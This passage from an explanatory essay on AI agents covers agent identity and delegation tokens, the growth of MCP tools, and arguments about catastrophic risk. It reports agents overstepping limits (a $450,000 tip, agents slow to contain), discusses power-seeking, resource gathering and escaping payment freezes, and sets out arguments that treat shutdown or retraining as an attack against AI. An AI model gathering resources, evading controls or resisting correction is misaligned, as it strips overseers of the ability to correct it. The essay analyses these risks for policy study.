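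The reply seems fairly strong for the payments agents make now. Hodge found that almost all the money paid through x402 was in USDC, which its issuer can freeze. An agent that only wants to buy data has no reason to avoid USDC, and most sellers probably wouldn't accept anything more obscure. The reply is weaker against an agent, or a criminal operator, that is trying to stop its money from being frozen. No issuer can freeze bitcoin or ether. Even with a stablecoin, somebody has to identify the address and persuade the issuer to act before the money moves on, and persuading a company usually takes longer than a transfer, which can take seconds.

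Here too, limits set beforehand do more than withdrawing capacity later. A wallet that could not sign transfers worth more than $1,000, in any currency, would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 tip. Marino and Juels suggest research on kill switches for smart contracts that agents create. A kill switch would have to be in the contract before the agent published it. An owner who keeps a copy of the private key can try to move the money somewhere safe, though the agent could move it first.

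### Whose agent was it?

To withdraw capacity from an agent, somebody has to know which agent acted and for whom. Suppose a hotel receives a thousand unwanted emails from an address shared by three furniture shops' agents. Blocking the address cuts off all three shops. If the hotel knows which agent sent the emails, it can block only that agent. If it knows whose agent it was, it can call the owner, who can revoke the agent's access everywhere.

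*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues, assesses *agent identifiers*, real-time monitoring and activity logs for this purpose. A simple identifier shows whoever deals with the agent that an AI system is involved. A more detailed one could also identify the particular copy of the agent, its developer and its user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds certification of facts about how an agent behaves and *identity binding*, which links the agent to a person or organisation that the law can hold responsible.

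An identifier alone doesn't show who authorised what. For that, the credential can include a record of delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard from 2020, provides fields for this. In the loading-bay example, the courier agent's token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "owner@shop.example",
  "scope": "loading-bay:book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "courier-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "shop-agent" }
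  }
}
```

The courier's agent is acting for the shop's owner and got its permission through the shop's agent. If the owner disconnects the shop's agent, the issuer can find every token with that agent in its chain and cancel those too. But under the standard, services must base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only, so a hotel booking system that follows it wouldn't use distrust of the shop's agent as a reason to refuse the courier's agent.

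By late 2026, these papers' proposals had been adopted unevenly. The payment companies' signed mandates and Web Bot Auth, a method for identifying agents to websites, each cover part of what was proposed, and Ethereum developers have proposed ERC-8004, a trust layer for agents. But registration is voluntary, and few of the agents that spend money on blockchains have declared owners.

Websites can use a file called robots.txt to list automated visitors they don't want, but compliance is voluntary. Search Engine Journal found that Amazon's file lists 99 agents that Amazon wants kept out of the entire site. Meta's agent Muse isn't among them, because Meta hasn't published a name that websites could list it under. Meta says that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", so its visits to Amazon look like ordinary customer sessions. Amazon still managed to block Muse, so it evidently had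 some other way to recognise it.

Amazon's list also shows why a developer might not want its agent to identify itself. The 99 agents it names are denied all access, while unnamed visitors fall under Amazon's general rules, which leave product pages open. As long as agents are excluded for identifying themselves, developers have a commercial reason to make their agents look like people, and reliable identifiers will probably spread only where they gain an agent access, for example where a merchant accepts orders from identified agents but refuses other agents.

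Identifiers would also make it easier for a large platform to keep competitors out. This was a concern in the Perplexity case, where the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity together with Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI (EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026)). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law (Knight Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*). The judges had some sympathy with this side, saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)).

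Identifiers can also reduce privacy. If an agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bookshop and a dating site, the three can combine what they know about its user. The agent could use a different identifier for each, with a trusted company keeping the list that connects them and disclosing it only under a court order. That would protect the user's privacy from the three businesses, but not from the company that keeps the list. The pharmacy would also be unable to tell if the bookshop had banned the agent for fraud.

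## Why do services built for AI use widen the range of separable capacity?

Before a hotel can shut an agent out of its loading-bay bookings, it has to have decided that a booking service for agents was worth setting up. Many more owners of services now make that decision, and falling costs are probably a large part of the reason. The argument has four steps:

1. A capacity is usable when the cost of finding it, connecting to it, instructing it, paying for it and checking the result is below its value.
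2. Interfaces built for AI lower these costs.
3. Smaller and more specialised capacities then become worth using, so suppliers have a reason to offer them separately.
4. An agent can combine each new capacity with the ones it already has.

The first step is close to a definition. The other three are claims about the world, and any of them could fail.

### A bridge check for fifty cents

Suppose a company offers a service that checks whether a van of a given height will fit under every bridge on a route. The furniture shop estimates that each check saves it $3 in detours, and the service charges 50 cents per check.

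Without an interface for AI, the shop pays a programmer $600 to connect its delivery software to the service. An employee then spends ten minutes per delivery entering the route, dealing with the bill and reading the answer, which costs $2 at $12 an hour. After that cost, the shop gains 50 cents per check, so it needs 1,200 deliveries to recover the $600. With an interface for AI, suppose finding and connecting to the service costs $6 and each check costs 10 cents in computing. The shop now gains $2.40 per check and is ahead after three deliveries.

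In general, if *v* is the value of one use, *p* the price, *t* the cost of instructing, paying and checking each time, and *F* the one-off cost of finding and connecting, then *n* uses are worthwhile if

*n*(*v* − *p* − *t*) > *F*.

The supplier's sums change too. If running the service costs $5,000 a year plus 10 cents a check, it needs 12,500 checks a year to break even. At the old costs, only large fleets would bother with it. Three fleets making 2,000 deliveries each would buy 6,000 checks, and the service would close. At the new costs, a thousand small shops making 20 deliveries each would add 20,000 checks, and it would make a profit. (All these numbers are invented.)

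Interfaces for AI don't reduce all five costs equally:

| Cost | What the interface changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Software can search lists of tools with descriptions | Choosing between similar tools, some with misleading descriptions |
| Connecting | One protocol replaces custom code | Opening an account and getting permission |
| Instructing | A schema states which inputs the tool needs | Knowing what to ask for |
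| Paying | Software can pay for each call | The price itself, and setting a budget |
| Checking | Results arrive in a predictable form | Finding out whether they are true |

Checking probably falls least. A schema can guarantee that the bridge service answers yes or no, but it can't make the answer right.

### Does the shop buy the check or do it itself?

Economists call such expenses *transaction costs*. In 1937 Ronald Coase used them to explain why firms exist when people could in principle buy each piece of work on the market. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) summarises his rule that a firm's boundary lies where organising one more activity inside it costs as much as buying that activity outside. The shop employs a route planner if that is cheaper than finding, hiring and checking a contractor for every delivery.

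*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) notes that transaction costs come largely from tasks such as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. AI agents may be able to do all of these at very low marginal cost. If so, firms will change what they make themselves and what they buy.

They think it may matter more that agents lower the threshold of what is "worth doing". If a sink leaks, an agent could diagnose the fault, find the part, compare plumbers and book one. It could also keep trying after failures that would make a person give up. Some of the resulting demand would be for services that nobody would otherwise have bought. The chapter is mostly theory and conjecture, and it leaves the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

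Lower transaction costs may not lead firms to buy more and make less, because the same agents also make it cheaper to organise work inside a firm. The shop may stop buying route plans if an agent can plan routes well from the shop's own records. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that automating search, contracting, monitoring, settlement and verification changes the boundary between firm and market, but doesn't assume that the results will be good. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes an analysis from the *California Management Review* concluding that agents reshape firms without removing the reason to have them. The analysis also warns of an "Illusion of Efficiency", in which a growing number of agents fail to coordinate.

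Capacity can become more separable whichever way the boundary moves. If a shop replaces its route planner with a program that has a defined interface, it can switch the program off, swap it for another or sell access to it, even if no one else uses the program.

### 10,000 connectors or 520

Suppose each of 20 AI systems needs to use the same 500 services. Without a common standard, each pair needs its own connector, which makes 20 × 500 = 10,000 connectors. If all the systems and services adopt one protocol, such as MCP, each implements it once, which makes 20 + 500 = 520 implementations.

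The standard helps new services most. To reach every AI system, the 501st service needs only one implementation with the standard, instead of 20 connectors. A large mail provider could expect people to write all 20 anyway, but the bridge service would probably get two or three at most.

The comparison assumes that every pair is worth connecting. If each service needed to reach only one AI system, 500 connectors would be enough, and the protocol would take slightly more work. If a connector and an implementation take the same amount of work, the protocol saves work only when more than 520 of the 10,000 pairs, about one in twenty, are worth connecting.

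Counting every possible combination of services would overstate the fourth step of the argument, because most combinations are useless. A list of 500 services contains 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million sets of three. A bridge check is useful with an email tool, because the agent can warn the hotel about a delay, but not with a tool that identifies birdsong. Many other combinations are redundant, since a shop with ten email tools to choose from needs only one. If one pair in a thousand is useful, 500 services provide about 125 useful pairs. That share may fall as the list grows, if people build the most obviously useful services first.

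A new service adds most when it supplies something that the others lack. For example, an agent can't use the bridge check unless it knows the route, so adding a route planner makes both usable. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* makes a similar point about whole economies. It divides AI agents' access to the human economy into six "gates": legal recognition, finance, digital infrastructure, physical infrastructure, scarce resources such as computing power, and the labour market. Each can be open, closed or subject to conditions, but the effect of opening one depends on the others. Access to payments matters far more if an agent can also earn money and acquire computing power. Donnat proposes this as a framework and doesn't measure how strong these interactions are.

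Combining services also adds overhead, because something has to choose between them, pass information along and notice failures. *Alignment as Institutional Design* applies Coase's reasoning to the parts of a single AI system and concludes that when too many parts compete for resources, the overhead of running the competition exceeds the benefit. An agent with a thousand tools may have the same problem.

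### How a person's skill becomes a service

Suppose one of the shop's employees can look at photographs of a broken chair and tell what the repair will cost. At first, anyone who wants her estimate has to employ her or ask the shop. The shop could turn her skill into a separate service in four stages:

1. It defines the input (three photographs and the model of chair) and the output (a price and a list of parts).
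2. It captures the skill in software, perhaps by training a model on her past estimates, or by giving a general model her rules and price list.
3. It tests the software on past repairs, to learn how often the estimate comes within 10% of the real cost.
4. It puts the software behind an interface and charges for each estimate.

The hotel's agent can now get an estimate at midnight, and so can a rival furniture shop. The service could continue if the employee resigned, although somebody would have to keep the prices up to date.

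In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe this as a move from fluid to crystallised intelligence. A general model that works out each solution afresh can be expensive and inconsistent, and its performance over repeated uses is hard to measure. Once a successful solution has become a reusable skill with a narrow interface, its success rate, cost, delay and typical failures are easier to estimate, so checking it should take less work. They also recommend specifying which tools and data a component may use and how others can verify its output. They argue for building AI this way but don't test how well such services do in a market.

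The service leaves out some of the employee's skill. The employee might notice that the hotel's chairs keep breaking because the staff stack them badly, and suggest a trolley instead of another repair. The service has no input for how the chairs are stacked and no output for suggesting a trolley. Marketplaces for small human tasks leave out workers' judgement in much the same way.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the broadest account of AI as a collection of services. Drexler proposes starting with a desired behaviour and asking how to implement it, rather than starting with a complex system and asking how it will behave. A buyer then needs to know what a service does but not how it works, so the supplier can replace a person with a program, or one model with another, behind the same interface.

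He pictures all possible tasks as a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space like a tile, and broader services cover larger regions. The gaps are tasks for which no service exists yet. Some services can develop new ones to fill a gap on request, though the first use requires extra data and computing for development. Services can also coordinate other services, so a complex job doesn't need one system that can do everything. In the shop's case, a delivery service might call on the route planner, the bridge check and the email tool.

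Drexler wrote this before large language models became common. These models make new services cheaper to develop, because a few pages of instructions to a general model may replace months of collecting data and training a specialized one. But they also make some services unnecessary. If the hotel's agent can estimate the repair cost from the photographs, the hotel has no reason to pay the shop for an estimate. Separate services should therefore last longest where they provide something that a general model lacks, such as private records, equipment, money or permission to act. For example, the shop's knowledge of what past repairs cost is still worth selling, as is the right to book the hotel's loading bay.

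### What have developers built so far?

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether the supply of separate capacities is growing. Stein counted public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

He searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a mark of interest from another user), and added servers from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. This produced 73,338 candidates. After he removed duplicates, servers without stars, projects that only contained documentation and projects that didn't clearly describe any tools, 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools remained. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then classified the tools.

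An *action tool* changes something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Other tools either read information or analyse it. People who classified a sample themselves agreed with the model on these three categories 81% of the time. They agreed with it 72% of the time on whether a server was *general-purpose*, meaning it gives access to an open environment such as the web or a whole computer.

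| | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,888 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers with payment tools | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI assistance | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

The number of tools grew 36-fold in 13 months. This fits the argument from lower costs but doesn't prove it, because MCP was only two months old in January 2025 and AI models also improved during this time. In addition, a new tool isn't always a new capacity. An outside developer published a tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, and programs had been able to use Google Calendar long before that. The tool made an existing capacity easier to attach to an AI agent. (Anthropic and OpenAI added their own calendar tools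 in April and August 2025, which suggests that public tools can be an early sign of what the large companies will offer.)

The growth rate is also approximate. Stein dated tools by when their server was created, but collected the descriptions of all servers created before October 2025 on a single day that month. Tools that developers added after creating a server therefore count towards the earlier total, which makes growth look slower. Projects that their owners deleted before the search are missing, which makes it look faster.

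### What downloads can and can't tell us

Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, to download records from the two main registries where programmers get packages. These servers had 78 million downloads in total. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

Download counts don't measure tool calls. Somebody may install a server once and never use it, or use it ten thousand times. An automated process that sets up a new virtual machine every hour may download the same server each time, while servers that run remotely need no download at all. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what businesses rely on.

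The rise in action tools' share from 27% to 65% could come partly from popular servers that bundle many of them, because the study counts one download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a mail server has one tool for reading messages and four for sending, forwarding, moving and deleting them, each download adds one to the count for reading and four to the count for action, even if the user's agent only ever reads. But the increase is large, and it was larger still among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. So although the exact shares are unreliable, developers have probably become more interested in agents that act.

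Payment servers attracted attention because an agent with money can get access to many other things. Their number rose about 34-fold, roughly in line with the growth in tools overall. But some of the 1,578 payment servers may be unable to move money. The study's text describes them as able to execute payments, while a caption describes them as having any payment tools, and one level of the classification includes servers that only display information such as past payments.

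To detect AI assistance, Stein looked for traces that coding agents leave in a project's first month, such as an automatic credit to Claude Code as a co-author. This method misses developers who copied code from a chatbot, but it counts any project with even one trace, so the 62% includes servers on which an AI did very little. The increase doesn't mean that AI systems decided which tools to build. It still supports the second step of the argument, because AI can make the interface easier to write as well as easier to use.

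Stein also points out that counts of public tools could eventually become misleading. If agents can write a reliable tool whenever they need one, the number of public tools may fall while the capacity available to agents keeps growing.

Most of the growth so far is in software. Programming and other IT work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service account for 14% of servers but only 5% of downloads. The IT share is 80% in usage figures from Smithery, which include remote servers, so the download records probably exaggerate the concentration somewhat. About half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States, though the registry that recorded locations mainly serves Western users.

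The tools also cover less of each profession than one might expect from their number. Stein found tools for tax filing, drone navigation and managing medication, but those in high-stakes occupations typically help with the less serious tasks. A medical tool might process an image but not authorise a prescription. Private tools, which Stein couldn't count, may handle more serious tasks.

### Do agents need services built for them?

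An agent that can operate a browser can use a company's website even if the company didn't design it for AI agents. Microsoft's Playwright, one of the official servers, gives agents this control of a browser. In Stein's data, general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools for action. Much of the demand for tools built for AI is therefore for ways to use systems that weren't designed for it.

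This weakens the second step of the argument, because agents can avoid much of the cost of connecting without any help from the service's owner. A dedicated interface is still cheaper for frequent use. Suppose using a browser to check one route on the website costs $1 in computing, while the dedicated tool costs $100 to set up and 10 cents per check. The browser is cheaper up to 111 checks, and the tool is cheaper beyond that. Dedicated interfaces should therefore matter most for repetitive work, while browsers give agents access to many services they need only once or twice.

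Agents may have a wider range of capacity than a count of dedicated tools implies, because they can also act through a browser. But capacity reached this way is less separable. The browser that lets an agent check bridges also lets it order timber and download malware, while a dedicated bridge-checking tool does little else. Stein notes that narrow tools are easier to govern because their purpose and risk are clear, as with a tool for transferring cryptocurrency.

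People downloaded general-purpose tools more often, but the tools' share of published servers stayed at about 21% throughout.

### What if firms close their services or charge more?

A protocol reduces the number of connectors needed, but not the number of permissions. If each of the 500 services has to approve each of the 20 AI systems, there are still 10,000 decisions to make, and some services will refuse, as Amazon did with Meta's agent.

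Shahidi and colleagues explain why a platform might refuse outside agents. They distinguish agents that customers bring from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A customer's own agent can compare prices on several sites and is unlikely to respond to uninformative advertising. The platform's agent can steer customers towards the products that earn the platform most. A firm that makes money from attention or from keeping customers on its site therefore has a good reason to block outside agents, slow them down or give them worse data.

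Closure mainly weakens the fourth step. If only the platform's own agent can use a service, the service may still work very well, but other agents can't combine it with anything elsewhere. An agent confined to one large shop could order chairs there but couldn't check whether another shop sells them for less. Closure weakens the third step less, because a company that sells bridge checks earns nothing by turning buyers away. The firms most likely to shut out other agents are those that make their money from visits rather than from the service itself.

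Charging for access, by contrast, raises *p* in the formula above, so the least valuable uses disappear. If the bridge service raised its price from 50 cents to $2.50, the shop would gain only 40 cents per check and would need 16 deliveries instead of 3 to come out ahead. At $2.95, it would lose money on every check. Shahidi and colleagues cite Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl, which lets website owners charge automated visitors. If agents send far more requests than people do, such a charge makes the agents' owners pay for the extra traffic.

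But a published price can also widen access. A website owner who gets nothing from automated visitors may well block them all, but might welcome them for a cent per page. Shahidi and colleagues expect some sites to offer separate interfaces for agents, with rate limits and machine-readable prices. Whether charges reduce the range of usable services depends on whether access would otherwise be free or unavailable.

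Cheap access can also reduce a service's value by overloading it. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, agents can write tailored job applications for almost nothing, and employers receive so many that choosing the right candidate becomes harder. Employers may then add fees or identity checks, which bring back some of the expense and effort that the agents removed.

### How many of the tools work?

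Stein's count relies on developers' descriptions of their tools. He didn't run all 177,436 of them, so some may be broken, abandoned or nearly identical to others. Use also appears concentrated in a small part of the list. Servers from registered companies such as PayPal and GitHub provide 8,469 tools, less than 5% of the total, but account for 58% of the 78 million downloads.

This is the strongest reason to distrust the headline number as a measure of capacity. A thousand unused calendar tools don't let agents do anything more than one good one does, and they may even make the good one harder to find. Shahidi and colleagues also expect people to manipulate agents' choices, as some already manipulate search rankings, so detecting manipulation may use up part of what automated search saves.

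Unreliable tools also weaken the case for combining services, because failures compound as they do over the steps of a long task. If a delivery plan uses five services and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan works about 77% of the time. An agent that can recognise a failure and try another supplier will do much better, but it can't tell that the bridge check gave a wrong answer until the van reaches the bridge.

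Step three still holds if only a small fraction of the new tools widen agents' range by doing something useful that previously required a programmer or an employee. If 1% of the tools in Stein's count did this, there would be more than 1,700 of them. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real share. Measuring it would require calling a random sample of the tools and comparing the results with the tools' descriptions.

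## What does separability mean for catastrophic risk?

In this debate, a *catastrophe* means harm on the scale of a pandemic or a major war, or a permanent loss of people's power to decide their own future. Nothing an AI system has done so far comes close. A bridge check is harmless, and most of the tools in Stein's count help with programming. But anyone who argues that AI could cause a catastrophe has to explain where its capacity to act would come from, which is easier if an AI system can attach the capacity it lacks.

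### Can software without a body do great harm?

A common objection is that great harm requires somebody to act in the physical world, and software has no body to act with. On this view, a dangerous AI system couldn't cause great harm until somebody built it an army of robots, and people would notice that.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because software can direct bodies, machines and money that belong to others. A general's capacity likewise consists mostly of soldiers who follow orders and factories that deliver shells, and few generals fire a weapon during a war. An AI manager has already hired shop staff through ordinary advertisements, and computers control much of the machinery in power grids and payment systems.

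Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, judge that current models can break into some computer systems but can't disable the American power grid by themselves, or pilot drones for days or weeks to carry out an assassination. A more skilful model could do both without a body or hardware of its own, because the grid and the drones already exist.

The best reply is that the suppliers an AI system acts through, such as couriers, banks and cloud providers, can refuse its orders. Each supplier a plan depends on is another chance for somebody to stop it. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes cloud providers, financial institutions and large software platforms as gatekeepers, because an agent can do little without access to their systems.

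A supplier's refusal gives less protection when other suppliers can replace it. If a plan needs five things, each available from only one supplier, and each supplier independently has a 20% chance of refusing, the plan gets all five only 33% of the time. But if ten suppliers sell the same thing and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, there is still a 65% chance that at least one agrees. Services built for AI make it easier to find and try the next supplier, so refusals protect less unless suppliers warn each other.

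A supplier also has to recognise what it should refuse, which is hard if it sees only one ordinary-looking task. So the objection is wrong about what is possible, but plans that need many scarce things from careful suppliers should still often fail.

### Harmless parts, dangerous whole

A harmless tool and a planner with no goals of its own can form a dangerous system once somebody connects them. A comment on Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's post gives the example of chaining an oracle, which only answers questions, to an actuator, which carries out the answers. If such a system tried to keep some quantity steady, for instance in content recommendation, it could cause strange and harmful distortions, even without any drive to preserve itself or much awareness of its situation.

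Suppose the furniture shop has a program that suggests ways to reduce the share of orders that arrive late, and a separate tool that cancels orders. The program's top suggestion is to cancel every order that might be late, including the hotel's forty chairs. The program only prints suggestions, so the dispatcher can reject this one. But if somebody had connected the program to the cancellation tool, the shop would have no late deliveries because it would have cancelled the hotel's order and every other order at risk of being late.

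Testing the two parts separately wouldn't have revealed this. The planner produced only text, and the tool cancelled exactly the orders it received. The harm came from giving the planner a badly chosen target and sending its answers to the tool without anyone reading them first. So assessing each part separately isn't enough to establish whether the whole system is safe.

Others argue that keeping the parts separate makes systems safer. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think a planner could in principle be free of *ulterior motives*, goals of its own that distort its plans. People can work out how to break into a house without wanting to burgle it. One reader of their post added that a system with no final goals would have no reason to seek power to achieve them. Another described a proposal in which a formal verification system checks what effects a plan will and won't have, so that nobody has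 to trust the planner. In the shop, such a check could reject any plan that reduces the number of chairs delivered.

This may be harder to achieve with very capable planners. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas concede that developers might not be able to build strong general-purpose planning without accidentally including some goal-directed behaviour. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that agency is a core part of how AI systems can become more intelligent, because solving a problem involves finding and starting the sub-goals that lead to a solution. If that is right, the best planners may also be the hardest to keep free of goals.

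Competition could also discourage separation. One reader imagined a superpower that believed it was falling behind and told its AI system to improve itself as fast as possible. The reader thought a unitary agent would probably be the fastest way to do that.

The two views are compatible. Separation gives people somewhere to put a check, such as the dispatcher's desk, but it doesn't protect anyone if people connect the parts without one. In practice, this means testing a planner together with the tools, credentials and limits it will have in use, and testing it again when these change. This is a lot of work, especially since an MCP server can add a tool in the middle of a task. Blocking new tools until somebody has tested them in combination would take less work, but it would make agents less useful.

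### Would an AI system gather resources nobody asked it to gather?

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to acquire resources and protect itself. His example is a chess-playing robot. More computing power would help it win, and it can't win once it's switched off. The idea that very different goals share the same useful means is now called *instrumental convergence*.

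The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith developed this into a six-step argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
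| Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still seem attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

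Purchasable capacity matters most for the estimated probability that harmful power-seeking grows into a permanent loss of human power. If it raised that probability from 40% to 60%, the total risk estimate would rise from about 5% to about 8%, and if it lowered the probability to 20%, the total would fall below 3%.

Separability could plausibly raise or lower catastrophic risk. It might raise the risk because an agent that can buy computing power doesn't have to build a data centre or break into one, so it can expand in minutes.

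But an agent that can rent capacity whenever it likes has less reason to stockpile it. If it has a large computation to run in October, it doesn't need to hold machines from June. It might still save money, but a growing bank balance is easier to monitor than hidden stores of computing power, accounts and tools. Purchases also leave records with sellers and payment companies. Buying should therefore make acquiring resources both faster and easier to detect, at least where the money passes through companies that verify their customers' identities.

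Whether separability also makes an AI system easier to stop depends on how quickly somebody reacts. Salib and Goldstein point out that people can switch off a system like GPT-4 instantly, but that is only true once people have decided to do it. OpenAI took 23 days to contain its agents after the first alert, and an agent can buy something in minutes.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also disputes instrumental convergence in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He used decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires. He found some bias towards choices that leave more options open later, and towards preserving the agent's desires, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

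Real AI systems, however, don't have random desires, because developers train them to do work that people will pay for. Money or computing power helps with much of that work. The scope of the goal probably matters more. An agent told to deliver forty chairs by Thursday has little use for a fortune, whereas one told to maximise the shop's profits indefinitely could always use more money.

The incidents of 2026 support only part of Omohundro's argument, because the agents took what they needed for their current tasks and aren't known to have saved anything for later.

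### How small a group could do it?

People who want to cause great harm have usually needed help, which is a safeguard because any helper might refuse or reveal the plan. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems able to automate an attack would greatly lower its cost and remove the need to recruit sympathetic experts.

If a plan needs 20 willing people, and each has an independent 10% chance of going to the police, the plan has a 12% chance of staying secret. If AI systems and hired services replace all but three of those people, that chance rises to 73%.

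But the group now depends on suppliers. If it uses ten, and each has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting something, the plan stays secret 44% of the time. To bring that back down to 12%, each supplier would need about a one-in-six chance of noticing and reporting something. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why supplier screening would have to improve as plans need fewer people.

Laboratory work is a particularly serious case because customers can order some of it remotely, so they may need neither a laboratory nor trained staff. The provider is the natural point of control, since it can check the order and the customer before doing any work. Many companies that make DNA to order belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening both sequences and customers. Companies outside the consortium may be less careful. If an AI agent places the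 order, the provider also needs to know which person or organisation is behind it.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had thousands of members, trained scientists and plenty of money. The attack killed more than a dozen people, but one might have expected a group with those resources to kill far more. This suggests that attackers sometimes lack reliable practical skill rather than willing helpers. That is reassuring if AI mainly replaces recruits, but less so if an attacker can hire reliable skill from a company, which again makes the company's screening important.

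A small group could already hold office. Governments need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and have sometimes been stopped when many refused. A leader who could give the same orders to AI agents would face fewer refusals. This danger doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own. Salib and Goldstein note that if two hostile groups each had a faithful AI system, the systems would still be in conflict.

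### What if people hand over the capacity willingly?

An AI system doesn't have to take anything if people keep giving it capacity because it does the work better or more cheaply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that humanity could lose control this way without any sudden takeover. In outline, the argument is:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
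2. As AI does more of this work, institutions need people less.
3. Competition puts pressure on any firm or state that keeps people in roles AI could fill more cheaply.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend influence in another. People without wages, for instance, have less money for political campaigns.

Separability makes each transfer of capacity to an agent easier because the transfer looks reversible. The furniture shop can replace its dispatcher with an agent this week and disconnect the agent next week. After five years, though, the dispatcher has another career, nobody else knows the routes, and customers expect an answer at midnight. The shop can still revoke the agent's credentials, but it may then be unable to deliver any chairs. A transfer is reversible only if the principal would survive losing the agent.

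The evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed so far. Sharp and colleagues cite economy-wide research that found the labour market fairly stable, but also studies of the most exposed industries that found less hiring for junior jobs. In some firms, AI helped less experienced workers most. Sharp and colleagues think this effect may not last once agents run whole workflows instead of assisting the people who run them.

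The best reply is that people would still own the firms and elect the governments, so they could use the wealth AI creates as they liked. People disagree mainly about whether votes and ownership would still give them control once institutions no longer needed their work. Oil-rich countries, whose governments depend less on taxing citizens, offer an imperfect comparison. Some are dictatorships, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil.

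Capacity may also pass to a few people rather than to AI systems. Sharp and colleagues distinguish whether someone has an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. These advantages compound. A hotel chain with a thousand excellent agents could compare every supplier's prices each morning in the time the furniture shop's one cheap agent takes to read its email. In studies they cite, stronger agents consistently got better deals from weaker ones.

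Cheap agents could also reduce inequality. A small shop could do work that once needed a department, and if extra quality brings diminishing returns, an adequate agent may serve it nearly as well as the best one. Sharp and colleagues don't measure which effect is larger. The worst case for catastrophic risk would be a few people having so much capacity that they no longer needed anyone else's cooperation.

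### Many agents moving money at once

Agents can also do great damage together even when each one acts reasonably. Suppose a million people let agents manage their savings, and each day each agent has a 1% chance of moving $5,000 out of a particular bank. If the agents decide independently, about $50 million leaves each day, and the total rarely varies by more than a million or so. If they all use the same model and read the same news, they may all make the same decision. In that case, nothing leaves on 99 days out of 100, and $5 billion leaves on the other day. The average is the same in both cases, but only the second is likely to destroy the bank.

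People can cause a bank run without AI. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day. AI agents could make such runs faster because they can act at any hour and log in without delay.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a better guide to how software behaves. According to a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a program began selling about $4.1 billion of futures without regard to price or time. Other automated traders passed contracts rapidly back and forth, and prices collapsed within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in trading gave buyers time to return, and the market began to recover.

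A spending cap on each agent wouldn't prevent this, because a million agents can each stay within a $5,000 limit. The bank or exchange needs its own limit on total movements, or a way to pause them. Variety among models and instructions would help too. Correlated action seems more likely than the other dangers to cause serious trouble soon, but a financial crash is usually recoverable. It would become catastrophic only if it spread to essentials such as food supplies or set off a larger conflict.

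### Should AI systems be able to own what they hold?

One policy is to deny AI systems property and contract rights, as the law does now. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's government bodies to recognise an AI system as a legal person. The safety case for withholding these rights is that an AI system that owned money could buy more capacity, and its principal would have no right to take the money back.

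Salib and Goldstein argue for the opposite policy, that future AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for basic wrongs. They have in mind systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason about people's decisions, and are strong enough to have some chance of winning a conflict with us, but not easily.

They model the present legal position as a game. For people, to "attack" includes shutting down or retraining the AI. For the AI, it includes anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their goals. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first:

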